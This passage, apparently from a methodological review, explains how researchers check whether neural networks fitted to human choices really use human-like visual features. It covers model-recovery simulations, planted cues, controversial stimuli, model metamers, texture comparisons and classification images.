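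CLIP ResNet-50 also scores highest of the 20 models on the real human choices, at 59.6 per cent. Since it tends to score highest no matter who made the choices, this result is poor evidence that people represent images as it does.

To look for causes, Avitan and Golan took the simulations with 4.2 million trials, subtracted each rival's accuracy from the generator's, and related this gap to properties of both networks. The gap was related to how much each network's similarities had shifted when it was fitted to human choices. It was smaller when the generator had shifted a lot, which made the generator harder to recover, and larger when the rival had shifted a lot. On a scale where 0 means no change in the pattern of distances between images, the shift was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-v2.

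A likely explanation is that a network whose similarities are far from human ones needs a drastic *W* to imitate people. When the analysis is repeated on simulated choices, the penalty pulls the network back towards its original similarities, and the fit fails to recover the network's own readout. CLIP ResNet-50 starts close to the human similarities and needs little adjustment. Fitting also makes the networks more alike. The correlation between two networks' distances was typically between 0.2 and 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards.

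The other factor was effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions carry most of the variation in a network's activations. Generators with a high effective dimensionality after fitting were harder to recover. The value was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet-B7. This finding is less certain than the one about shifts, because it disappeared when Avitan and Golan measured dimensionality differently. All these relationships are correlations across only 20 networks.

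### Accuracy against identifiability

If flexibility causes the problem, researchers could use a less flexible readout, but the networks then predict people's choices less well. The table summarises Avitan and Golan's results for the 20 networks, as percentages of held-out human choices predicted correctly. The noise ceiling is 67.8%.

| Evaluation | Lowest network | Average | Highest network |
|---|---|---|---|
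| Zero-shot | 36.9 | 43.2 | 53.7 |
| Reweighting (diagonal *W*) | 39.9 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Readout with 30 columns | 51.2 | 55.7 | 59.4 |
| Full linear readout | 50.7 | 55.5 | 59.6 |

The gap between the best and worst network shrinks from 17 points zero-shot to 9 points with a full readout, and the ranking changes. VGG19 beats a large SimCLR network by 8 points zero-shot but loses to it by about 1 point with the full readout. If a researcher reports only one of these evaluations, that choice partly determines which network appears better.

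Avitan and Golan repeated the recovery simulations at several levels of flexibility, using the same level to generate the choices and to analyse them. Recovery fell as predictive accuracy rose. Zero-shot comparisons of real data can still be misleading, however. In a zero-shot simulation, one of the candidate models has exactly the similarities that produced the choices, so with enough trials no other model can predict them better. Real choices don't come from an unmodified network, so a network with the right features can predict them worse than another network merely because it weights those features wrongly.

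They suggest other ways to ease the trade-off: choosing images on which the networks disagree, constraining the readout (for example by forbidding negative values, as SPoSE does), or training networks so that they need less adjustment afterwards.

### The same test without noise

Recovering the right model can be hard even when the choices contain no noise. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, ran a recovery test on noiseless data. To check the approach used in studies that compare networks with brain recordings, they replaced the recordings with activations from a known target network. The six candidate networks differed in design and included convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into it. The candidate with the same architecture as the target usually had a different random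 initialization, so it wasn't an exact copy.

Their flexible method was linear regression, which fits weights from a candidate's activations to each unit of the target. It ranked the right architecture first for most layers, but not for several layers of three networks. Some of these errors would have misled a neuroscientist. For example, CORnet-S sometimes scored highest when the target was ResNet18. Someone who didn't know the target was ResNet18 would have wrongly concluded that it had recurrent connections.

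Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of activations vary over the same images without fitting weights. It ranked the right architecture first for every target in this test, although some wrong ones came close. Both studies therefore find more errors with flexible methods, one using choices and the other activations. Their percentages can't be compared directly because the studies differ in data, candidates and the definition of success.

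CKA did less well when the target's exact architecture was missing from the candidates. To test whether candidates of the target's type would still score higher, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, leaving out the target's own architecture each time. The scores of the two types overlapped in almost all layers. With CKA, the difference between the types was not statistically significant in seven layers of ResNet34 and seven of the transformer ViT-L/16.

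Photographs and rendered objects separated the architectures better than pictures of texture and noise did, even in early layers, where one might expect texture images to work well. But the texture set contained only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000, so its small size may explain part of the difference.

### What recovery leaves open

In a simulation, the right model is always among the candidates unless the researchers remove it, but in a study of people it never is. A high recovery rate shows that the analysis can identify the right model when it is a candidate. This is necessary for a trustworthy comparison but doesn't guarantee that the winning model resembles people. The rate also depends on the set of candidates, and it fell from just under 80 to about 70 per cent with ten more networks.

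Identifying the network that best models a set of choices doesn't show which visual features the choices depend on. CLIP's activations, for example, carry information about colour, shape, material, written words and much else, so even if a simulation convinced everyone that CLIP was the best model, researchers still wouldn't know which of these mattered. A researcher who chooses the wrong network may still identify the right features. The two networks at the start of this section both carry information about colour and shape, so someone who mistook one for the other could still work out correctly how much each feature counts.

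Parameter recovery tests more directly whether a fit identifies the right features. The researcher simulates choices from a model with known weights, fits the same model to them, and compares the estimates with the true values. In the red-and-round experiment, a fit that penalises squared weights would return equal weights for colour and shape even if the simulated chooser used only colour. The researcher would then know, before testing anyone, to add pairs in which colour and shape point to different choices.

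*Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) applies both checks to small hand-built models of sequential choice. The analysis recovered one model perfectly but often misidentified the most complete model as one of two simpler ones. The complete model contains all the learning rules of the simpler ones, so its extra parts may have changed the choices too little to be detected. A psychologist who compares "colour and shape" with "colour alone" may similarly conclude that shape doesn't matter when the data were too weak to show its effect.

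### Planting a known cue

The equivalent check for methods that search a network for features is to plant a cue and see whether the method finds it. The experimenter knows what the cue is and controls how often it appears, whereas the horse watermark was an accident that researchers noticed only later.

The designs differ in what counts as finding the cue. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the cue is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Every X-ray of a collapsed lung in the training data shows one, so a classifier can detect the treatment instead of the disease. The candidate features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, with only a few active at once. An AI agent looks at the five training X-rays on which a feature is strongest, with the relevant regions marked,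 and rates the feature from 0 (evidence of the disease) to 10 (a device, border or similar giveaway).

Because the agent's instructions mention the drains, a correct rating shows that the agent can recognise a cue it has been warned about, which is easier than noticing one nobody suspected. The rating also covers only what activates the feature, so checking whether the classifier relies on that feature requires a separate test.

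*Hide and Seek* (2026) directly measures how much a classifier relies on a feature. Itadds a block of solid colour at a fixed position in some of the training images, with a different colour for each class. It trains 11 classifiers, with the block in 0 to 100 per cent of each class's images, in steps of 10. For each classifier, it takes the accuracy on clean images and subtracts the accuracy on images where the block appears at the same rate as in training. A classifier that scores 70 per cent on clean images and 95 per cent on images with blocks has a gap of −25 points. The study then correlates this gap with the strength of the attributions, the scores by which an explanation method divides credit among visual concepts.

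Varying the rate is better than using a single classifier with a cue in every image, because it shows whether an explanation changes when reliance does. But a correlation over 11 steadily changing values is a lenient test. Any attribution score that moves in one direction as blocks become more common will correlate with the gap, so a method can get a good result without identifying the block.

Another type of method produces a counterfactual, which is an altered copy of an image that the classifier labels differently. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates how a watermark can serve as a test. If the altered copy changes the object, the classifier may be using a valid feature. If the object stays the same and the watermark becomes more opaque, the classifier has probably learned to use the watermark. This only works if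 people can see what changed. Some tiny alterations that look like random noise also change a classifier's label without revealing a feature people can name.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a method names the right features. The team built 130 object recognisers that rely on known attributes of 18 kinds, such as the colour of a bus or a beach behind a bird. Each recogniser combines an object detector with a second detector for the attribute, and lowers its score when the attribute is missing. Because the reliance is built in this way, rather than by planting cues in training images, the intended reliance is known exactly, provided the attribute detector works. However, a cue that a network learns for itself may be more entangled with other features.

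SAIA is an AI agent that proposes an attribute, generates or edits images to test it, and reads the recogniser's scores. It then compares the scores for new images made with and without the attribute. If the scores don't differ as expected, it revises its explanation and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

The hardest recognisers relied on two attributes. The table shows how often SAIA found both attributes, compared with MAIA, an earlier agent that doesn't check its conclusions on new images.

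| What the recogniser requires for a full score | Both found by SAIA | Both found by MAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes together | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either attribute | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

These rates are rough because there were so few recognisers: the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is 28 to 99 per cent for 4 of 5, and 1 to 72 per cent for 1 of 5. The difference still makes sense, because an agent that finds one of two sufficient attributes already has an explanation that works on most of its test images, so it may stop looking. Given a recogniser for benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Many of those are wooden, so the explanation would have predicted many scores correctly.

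On the main set of recognisers, a language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three other methods and chose the one closer to the truth. When reliance was strong, it preferred SAIA's in about 60 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. SAIA's descriptions predicted scores less well when the planted reliance contradicted a stereotype, as with an apron detector that favours men. Li and colleagues suspect that the agent's expectations limit the explanations it considers. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant to find unexpected cues, and a test using only familiar cues would not have revealed it.

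*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) scores how well a method locates a feature rather than whether it names it. The paper adds a patch to images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that a network that learns the patch will misclassify a ship with the patch as a dog. The method traces such an error to a harmful training image and maps the pixels responsible. The score is the share of the map's top 10 per cent of pixels that falls inside the patch, and it rises as the patch becomes more common in training. The right baseline is the patch's share of the image area, which a random map would score on average.

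All these tests begin with a network whose cue is known. They can show whether the method finds the feature a fitted model uses, but not whether a model fitted to a person's choices uses the same feature as the person. To test both steps, a researcher can simulate a chooser that uses only shape, collect its choices on the study's real images, fit the network to those choices, and run the feature-finding method on the result. If the method reports colour, at least one of the two steps has failed.

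### Running and reporting the check

It is best to run a recovery simulation before collecting data, when its result can still change the experiment. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, a study of how similar people find pairs of faces. For each kind of face, they generated 36 sets of pairs designed to make six networks disagree. They discarded sets with unnatural-looking faces and kept 12, guided by how well the simulation could recover the right network from each set.

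Guo and colleagues also trained every network three times from different random starts. One copy helped to design the images, a second supplied the predictions, and a third, which had played no part in the design, generated the simulated responses. With a single copy, the right network could have won because of quirks of one training run. Because they didn't know which layer would match people best, they let any layer of a network generate the responses and counted a success if any layer of the right network won. Finally, they added increasing amounts of noise and plotted recovery against it. Such a curve helps a reader judge whether the design would still work with real participants, who respond inconsistently.

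Their networks had no weights fitted to the judgments. If a study does fit a readout to the judgments, the simulation has to include that fitting, with the same number of trials, the same split of images and the same search for the penalty as the real analysis. This can take a lot of computing time. Avitan and Golan's main analysis took 10,800 simulations at about 9.5 minutes each, or nine to ten days on eight graphics processors. A study with five candidates and one dataset size needs far fewer simulations.

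A report should give the full confusion matrix, which counts how often each candidate wins for each generator, because an average can hide a biased winner. Suppose there are five candidates. Network A wins 90 per cent of the simulations in which it generated the choices. Each of the other four wins 70 per cent of its own and loses the remaining 30 per cent to A. Average recovery is 74 per cent. Now A comes first on the real data. If one of the five is right and all were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is A is

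$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 4 \times 0.3} = 0.43$$

If one of the other four networks had come first, and A's losses were spread evenly among them, the probability that it was the right one would be 0.97. The same average therefore justifies a confident conclusion when any of those four comes first, but hardly any conclusion when A does.

The simulation is also worth running with the generator removed from the candidates, since this is closer to the situation with people. If the winner then usually shares the generator's training objective, a claim about objectives has some support. Otherwise, the study should not make one.

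Researchers who plant a cue, such as a watermark, in a network's training images should report how strong and how common the cue was. They should also test networks trained without it, because otherwise a method that reports a watermark in every network would get a perfect score. Whoever runs the method shouldn't know which networks were trained with the cue. An independent measurement, such as the accuracy gap between clean and cued images, should confirm that the network came to rely on the cue, because if the network ignored it, a method that reports no reliance is correct.

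## Testing the fitted model on new images and experiments

Collecting more choices on the same kind of image often fails to show which of several fitted models is right, because models that predict the same data well mostly agree on similar images. Avitan and Golan's recovery rates, for example, levelled off below 80 per cent even with millions of trials.

Two classifiers that each label 99 per cent of test photographs correctly can disagree on at most 2 per cent of them, so a thousand new photographs will contain at most about 20 that could tell the two apart. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that the more accurate of two models isn't necessarily the more human-like one. For example, owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could separate pets from wild animals by the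 traces each kind of camera leaves in the picture, and it might be more accurate than one that uses the animals' appearance.

To tell fitted models apart, researchers need images or experiments for which the models make different predictions. They can vary one property of an image and compare the responses, synthesise an image on which two models disagree, or synthesise an image that a model treats as identical to a natural one and check whether people can still recognise it. Each test is harder to pass by luck than the one before. Two models may agree about a controlled experiment, but when they disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong. The last test can reveal an error in a single model without comparing it to another, and researchers don't have to guess in advance which feature the model gets wrong.

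### Good predictions from the wrong features

*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known argument for controlled experiments. The paper disputes the claim that networks trained to recognise objects are the best models of human vision. Much of the evidence for that claim comes from benchmarks such as Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict behaviour and brain recordings from people and monkeys. Brain-Score averages results over all the images in a dataset. One of its behavioural datasets comes from experiments that altered pictures in 17 ways, such as removing the texture but keeping the edges, and the average hides the effect of each alteration.

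Bowers and his co-authors found that a network can predict a system that works differently, much as a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one. They added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, positioned according to the photograph's category, and the networks learned to classify the photographs by the patch. They then compared such a network with recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the monkey's object-recognition pathway.

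For this comparison, they used representational similarity analysis, which measures how differently each system responds to every pair of images and correlates the two sets of differences. Suppose the differences between a monkey's neural responses to three categories, taken in pairs, are 1, 2 and 3. An experimenter can put the patches for these categories at positions 0, 1 and 3 along a line, so the distances between them are also 1, 2 and 3. The two sets of differences can then correlate perfectly even if the network's activations reflect only the position of the patch.

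In the experiment, a network that classified by patches scored almost as high as one pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on unaltered photographs, when the patch positions followed the monkey data. With other positions, its score fell. The experimenters chose the positions to produce this result, so it shows that a high score can come from the wrong feature but not that this happens often. Natural photographs contain similar coincidences because an object's outline and surface texture usually go together, so a network could use texture to predict a brain response that depends on shape.

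### What networks miss

Bowers and colleagues also list psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce, including one about the relations between an object's parts. Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people to recognise objects made of a few lines, then showed them altered versions. In some, one line had moved from above its neighbour to below it. In others, two lines had moved, which changed more pixels but kept all the above-and-below relations. People often mistook the versions with two moved lines for the original, but they rarely made that mistake when a relation had changed. Networks trained on the same objects accepted both kinds as the original, even after explicit training on such relations.

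Networks can label some silhouettes correctly, so they can use shape when there is no texture. When Baker and colleagues jittered the contours of the silhouettes, which spoiled the local edges but left the overall shape, the networks did badly. The networks did better when the researchers rearranged the parts, which kept many local edges but destroyed the overall shape. People show the opposite pattern. A network that relies on "shape" in a test that only compares shape with texture may therefore still use a different kind of shape from people.

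People are also sensitive to how shapes group together. In one task they see two vertical lines, one above the other, and judge whether the top one is shifted to the left or right. A square around the lines makes this harder. Adding more squares beside the first makes it easier again, probably because people group the squares together and see the lines separately. Psychologists call this effect uncrowding, and standard networks don't show it.

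These experiments are more informative than a low benchmark score because each failure points to something the model lacks, such as sensitivity to relations or to the overall outline. Researchers can't work out what to change just from knowing that a score is ten points below the noise ceiling.

### The case for keeping the networks

The journal published 29 commentaries with the article. In one of them, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agree that some claims about networks were exaggerated, but they think the listed failures describe networks only at one point in time. Networks used to break down on distorted images, but some now match or outperform people on many distortions. They also used to favour texture over shape, but some now favour shape about as much as people do. Most networks learn only to label still pictures, so the commentators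 aren't surprised that networks fail at tasks such as uncrowding. For many of these tasks, no other model that takes an image as input succeeds either.

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, complain that the critics dispute the leading models without offering alternatives and that they favour a separate model for each phenomenon. They also announce that Brain-Score will add new comparisons between models and people. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), in *Going after the bigger picture*, accept that overall predictive power isn't enough, but call prediction a necessary condition and a good starting point. They also object that the critics counted their 2016 study with Kubilius among the prediction-based experiments, although it varied shape and category independently to test a specific hypothesis.

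The critics replied that they had never proposed abandoning networks and had recommended further work on them. They rejected the idea that a model must be able to process photographs to be taken seriously. The model JIM, for instance, recognises only simple line drawings but accounts for people's sensitivity to the relations between parts. The critics also acknowledged some successes. Networks trained on ImageNet are sensitive to many of the shape properties that the 2016 study tested, which surprised the critics until they replicated it. But they noted that few commentators had answered their main objection, that confounded features can produce good predictions.

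That objection still applies to anyone who wants to infer features from choices. The lack of a rival model is a good reason to keep using a network for prediction, but it doesn't make the network's features the same as people's. Rapid progress doesn't answer the objection either, because each new network needs its own tests. However, a network that fails at uncrowding may still be a valid model of which chair people find comfortable, unless the failure involves a feature that the study makes claims about.

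### Tests that a false claim would fail

Bowers and several co-authors later called for severe tests, an idea they took from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. Mayo (2026) discusses their proposal in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* and gives a minimum requirement. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of revealing the claim's flaws.

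Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a fitted network relies on overall shape, as people do. If it does, it has a 95 per cent chance of predicting held-out choices well. If it doesn't, the chance might still be 90 per cent, because texture and shape go together in the photographs. Good predictions should therefore raise the researcher's probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent. Now suppose the network is tested on rearranged silhouettes, and has a 90 per cent chance of passing if it relies on overall shape and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Passing this test should raise the probability from 50 to 90 per cent.

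Mayo also recommends calling the failures "falsifying" rather than "negative" results. A null result usually means that a study didn't find an effect, which is weak evidence. In the experiment on relations between parts, people and networks responded differently to the same change, which contradicts the claim that they use the same features.

In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers reports some progress, such as a Brain-Score competition for tests that make models fail. But he says that reviewers and editors still prefer studies that find similarities. Two machine-learning conferences had rejected MindSet, a toolkit for running psychological experiments on networks, a total of three times. One reviewer objected that it was unclear how the results would help improve the models. Bowers is describing rejections of his own work, so his account doesn't show how common the bias is.

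His other example is Centaur, a model fitted to human behaviour that predicted held-out data better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 psychological experiments. When Bowers and colleagues changed the materials in a test of short-term memory, Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. It also produced responses with a reaction time of 1 millisecond, or any other time the researchers requested. *Nature*, which had published Centaur, declined to publish the criticism, partly because the model's creators had acknowledged that it wasn't a theory. That may be a fair defence of Centaur as a predictor. But someone who inferred the mechanisms of human memory from the model because of its predictive success would have been wrong, and the held-out data would not have revealed the error.

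### Images made to divide two models

A controlled experiment requires researchers to guess which feature separates the models. Golan and colleagues let a computer search for images on which two models disagree, which they call controversial stimuli. They tried this first on models that recognise handwritten digits. To find an image that model A sees as a 7 and model B as a 3, they defined a score:

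$$c = \min\{p_A(7),\ 1 - p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1 - p_B(7)\}$$

Here *p*_A(7) is the probability model A assigns to the image containing a 7. Each model computes a separate probability for each digit, so these probabilities don't have to add up to 1. The score is only as high as its lowest term, so it is high only if A assigns a high probability to a 7 and a low one to a 3, and B does the reverse. The table gives invented values for three images.

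| Image | A: 7 | A: 3 | B: 7 | B: 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 7 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Partway through the search | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| End of the search | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The search starts with random noise and works like training a network, except that the computer adjusts the pixels to raise the score and keeps the weights fixed. It stops when the score no longer improves. The computer actually maximises a smoothed version of the score, which is easier to optimise. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75. Sometimes the search finds no such image, for example when both models associate the same images with each digit.

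The researchers compared nine digit models and selected 20 controversial images for each of the 36 pairs of models. Thirty people saw these 720 images and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each digit from 0 to 9 was to be present. People could give every digit a low rating, which mattered because many of the images looked meaningless. The researchers then correlated each model's probabilities with each person's ratings.

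The winner was Analysis by Synthesis, a generative model. It learns a separate model of what images of each digit look like, and labels a new image with the digit whose model accounts for it best. Most of the others were discriminative models, which only learn to map images to labels. When the search set two discriminative models against each other, it typically produced images in which the models confidently detected different digits and people saw no digit. When it set a discriminative model against a generative one, people usually saw the digit that the generative model had detected.

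Golan and colleagues checked several other explanations. Giving a discriminative model a separate network for each digit didn't make it more human-like, and a classifier built on features learned from natural photographs didn't outperform the generative model. The generative model also stayed ahead when the search started from real digits instead of noise. But on the 100 ordinary digits alone, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better than the generative model did, so a test using only ordinary digits would have favored the discriminative models.

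A second experiment tested seven models and 60 people on small colour photographs in ten categories. The Joint Energy Model, which learns both to label images and to model what they look like, did best overall. It beat a discriminative network with the same architecture, so architecture doesn't explain that difference. But unlike that network, it refines its representation of an image in 20 steps before answering. On the controversial images alone, it wasn't significantly better than two discriminative networks that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it. This weakens the suggestion that people recognise objects with something like a generative model.

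None of the models in either experiment reached the noise ceiling, so even the winners only did better than their rivals.

The method carries over to choices between two options. In the red-and-round example, a red square paired with a green round object is controversial, because someone who goes by colour usually takes the square and someone who goes by shape usually takes the round object. Guo and colleagues used the same principle to design their pairs of faces. A search that starts from noise may not suit a study of preferences, though, since few people prefer one noise pattern to another. Researchers can instead search a collection of real photographs for pairs on which the models disagree. This gives more natural images but may miss the largest disagreements.

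### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical to people, because the eye has only three types of colour sensor and both mixtures affect them equally. Such pairs, called metamers, show which differences a visual system discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

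To make a model metamer, they show the network a natural image *x* and record the activations *f*(*x*) at one stage. They then take an image of random noise *x*′ and adjust its pixels to reduce the normalised distance between the two sets of activations:

$$\frac{\lVert f(x') - f(x) \rVert}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

Nothing else constrains the pixels, so *x*′ can differ from *x* in any way that leaves the activations at that stage unchanged. Suppose a stage had just one unit, which added the brightness of two pixels. An image with pixel values 3 and 1 would then be a metamer of one with values 2 and 2, although only the first contains an edge. In a network without feedback connections, later stages receive only this stage's output, so their activations match too and the network gives both images the same label.

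Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched those of the original image far better than the activations of random pairs of images matched each other, by three measures, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. They then showed people natural images and metamers, each followed by a noise mask, and asked them to pick one of 16 categories for each image. Guessing would give about 6 per cent correct.

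Metamers from the early stages of a network often closely resembled the original image. People recognised progressively fewer metamers from later stages, and performed near chance on those from the latest stages. Many of these looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern, so they weren't consistently seeing some other object. Feather and colleagues first tested five networks, including those then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of brain prediction. Five more networks, trained on larger datasets, gave similar results.

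The failure shows that the network ignores differences that matter to people. It has a direct consequence for the fits described earlier, which learn a linear readout from a late layer. If two images produce the same activations, any readout gives them the same transformed activations, so the fitted model predicts the same choices for both. When people see a dog in one image and noise in the other, no amount of choice data will correct that prediction. (The match is only approximate in practice, so an extreme readout could exaggerate what small differences remain.)

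Passing the test would be weaker evidence than failing it. Every natural image is a perfect metamer of itself, so some recognisable metamers always exist, and a search could find only those by chance. The test also misses errors in which a network responds to something that people ignore, such as a faint pattern of noise. An unrecognisable image doesn't directly identify what the network has discarded. To find that out, researchers have to change the network and see whether its metamers become more recognisable.

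### Which changes help

Feather and colleagues tried several such changes. Training without labels made little difference at the final stages, so the problem doesn't come from learning to name objects. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, also made little difference. A network can therefore become more human-like on a test that pits shape against texture and still discard information that people need.

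Adversarial training made metamers from late stages significantly more recognisable, though still less so than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not. Among adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to small changes didn't have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31), so resistance may not explain the improvement.

A more specific cause of unrecognisable metamers may be that networks confuse fine patterns with coarse ones. This can happen when a network shrinks its internal maps of an image by keeping only some positions without first smoothing the map, as many networks do. The evidence comes from two altered versions of AlexNet, an early object-recognition network. One smoothed its maps to reduce this confusion, and the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex. Both resisted adversarial changes equally well,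 but people recognised the smoothing version's metamers more often.

People recognised a network's metamers more easily when other networks could too. Networks therefore seem to differ in what they ignore, since networks that all ignored the same things would recognise each other's metamers even when people couldn't. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) generates images that match the activations of several networks at once, so that the other networks constrain features that one network ignores. Groups of convolutional networks produced natural-looking, recognisable images even from late layers, but groups of transformers did not. Adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but were still hard to recognise. Late-layer metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, so this test gives little sign that newer designs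 have solved the problem. For a study of choices, the result suggests combining several convolutional networks before fitting a readout, although these findings don't show that doing so would recover the features people use.

### Texture

Networks are so sensitive to texture that it is a natural place to look for agreement between them and people. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that score well on Brain-Score also group textures as people do. They used 5,640 photographs in 47 classes, such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven", based on people's labels.

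They described each photograph by its Gram matrices, a standard summary of texture. If *F*_im is the activation of filter *i* at position *m*, the entry for filters *i* and *j* is

$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

The entry is large when the two filters respond strongly at the same places. Summing over positions discards where those places are, so a patch of stripes gets about the same description wherever the stripes are in the image.

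De Paolis and colleagues used a program to sort the photographs into 47 clusters by the similarity of their Gram matrices, separately for each of five layers in 12 convolutional networks. They then measured how much information a photograph's cluster gives about its class. Perfect agreement would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits, and the best result was about 2.7 bits. At that level, knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty from that of 47 equally likely classes to that of about seven.

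A network's score on this measure was barely correlated with its Brain-Score (−0.13 with the overall average). With only 12 networks, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. All 12 were also convolutional networks trained on the same images. The low agreement with people's classes may be partly due to the clustering, which gave every entry of the Gram matrix a fixed importance. A readout fitted to people's judgments might find texture information that the clusters missed, so the study shows only that the networks' Gram matrices don't group textures as people do without further fitting.

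Newer kinds of network may match people better. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) reports a correlation with people of 0.66 for VGG-19, an older convolutional network, and of 0.94 to 0.96 for CLIP, DINO-v2 and iGPT, none of which learned from category labels. But judging by the paper's *p*-values, these correlations come from only about six data points, so even a gap between 0.66 and 0.96 could easily be chance.

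All these tests start with changes that a model ignores and check whether people ignore them too. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) instead use people's responses to guide the search. They use a network to define directions in which to alter a photograph, in this case changes to the photograph's Gram matrices at an early, a middle and a late layer. A participant briefly sees the original and the altered version, then a third image identical to one of them, and says which one it matches. The program adjusts the size of the alteration after each response to find where people begin to notice it.

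People were less sensitive to changes in the early layer's statistics than in the late layer's. Kamao and colleagues conclude that this network matches people less well in early processing, which seems to conflict with the metamer results, where the mismatch appeared in late stages. But the experiments measured different things. Feather and colleagues matched all the activations of a stage and asked whether people could still name the object, while Kamao and colleagues changed a summary of texture and asked whether people could see any difference. The size of a change is also hard to compare across layers. The program measured it relative to how much each statistic varies among 1,000 photographs, and a typical variation in an early layer may be harder to see.

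## Estimating features from trial-by-trial choices

Unlike the tests in the previous section, reverse correlation doesn't need a model or a feature to start from. The experimenter adds random variation to every image, records the choices, and then looks for what images that got the same answer have in common. If the area around the mouth tended to be darker on trials where a person answered "male", the darkness probably pushed the person towards that answer.

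*Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) describes an early example from 1996. An observer looked at two short horizontal lines side by side, partly hidden by visual noise, and judged whether the right one was level with the left one or a pixel higher. Only the right line moved, so a perfect observer would have ignored the left one. Analyzing the noise from 1,600 trials showed that this observer used both lines, without anyone having to propose the left line as a feature first. He was presumably unsure of the lines' exact position and had to compare them.

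### The classification image

The standard experiment has two stimuli, 1 and 2, and the observer says which one appeared. On each trial, the computer adds white noise, which changes the brightness of every pixel by an independent random amount. The analyst sorts the trials by stimulus and answer and averages the noise within each group. If *n̄*_sr is the average noise on trials with stimulus *s* and answer *r*, the classification image is

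$$c = (\bar{n}_{12} - \bar{n}_{11}) + (\bar{n}_{22} - \bar{n}_{21})$$

It has one value per pixel, positive where extra brightness went with the answer "2". Each bracket compares trials with the same stimulus, so, apart from chance, a difference can arise only if the noise affected the answers.

The method works exactly for a linear observer, who multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds the results, and answers "2" if the total exceeds a criterion. The weights form the observer's template. People sometimes give different answers to the same noisy image, so the model adds internal noise to the total.

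We can see why the average noise reveals the template by treating each noise pattern as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, then rotating the axes so that one points along the template. The answer depends only on the position along that axis. White noise is independent and equally strong in all directions, so the positions along the other axes are unrelated to the answer and average to zero. The average noise is therefore a multiple of the template.

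Suppose an image has just two pixels, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The pixel noise and the internal noise both have a standard deviation of 1, and the observer gives each answer half the time. For one stimulus, the averages are:

| Pixel | Weight | Average noise, answer "2" | Average noise, answer "1" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.90 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.34 | −0.34 | 0.68 |

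The differences have the same 4 to 3 ratio as the weights. Without internal noise they would be 1.28 and 0.96, which is the same ratio. Internal noise shrinks the classification image but doesn't change its pattern.

Errors are especially informative. If an observer wrongly answers "2" on 16 per cent of the trials with stimulus 1, the average noise on those trials is about five times as strong as on correct trials, because only unusually misleading noise produces a rare error.

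### When the estimate goes wrong

With too few trials, chance differences hide the template. In the two-pixel example, a thousand trials give each difference a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to reveal the template. But if the observer spreads the same total weight evenly over an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each weight is 0.01 and the expected difference is 0.011. That difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 126,000 trials. Researchers therefore smooth the result or vary fewer things at once. *Classification images* (2011), a review, lists prior assumptions that reduce the number of unknowns among the method's main developments. These assumptions can also introduce patterns, just as a penalty on squared weights can divide credit evenly between colour and shape.

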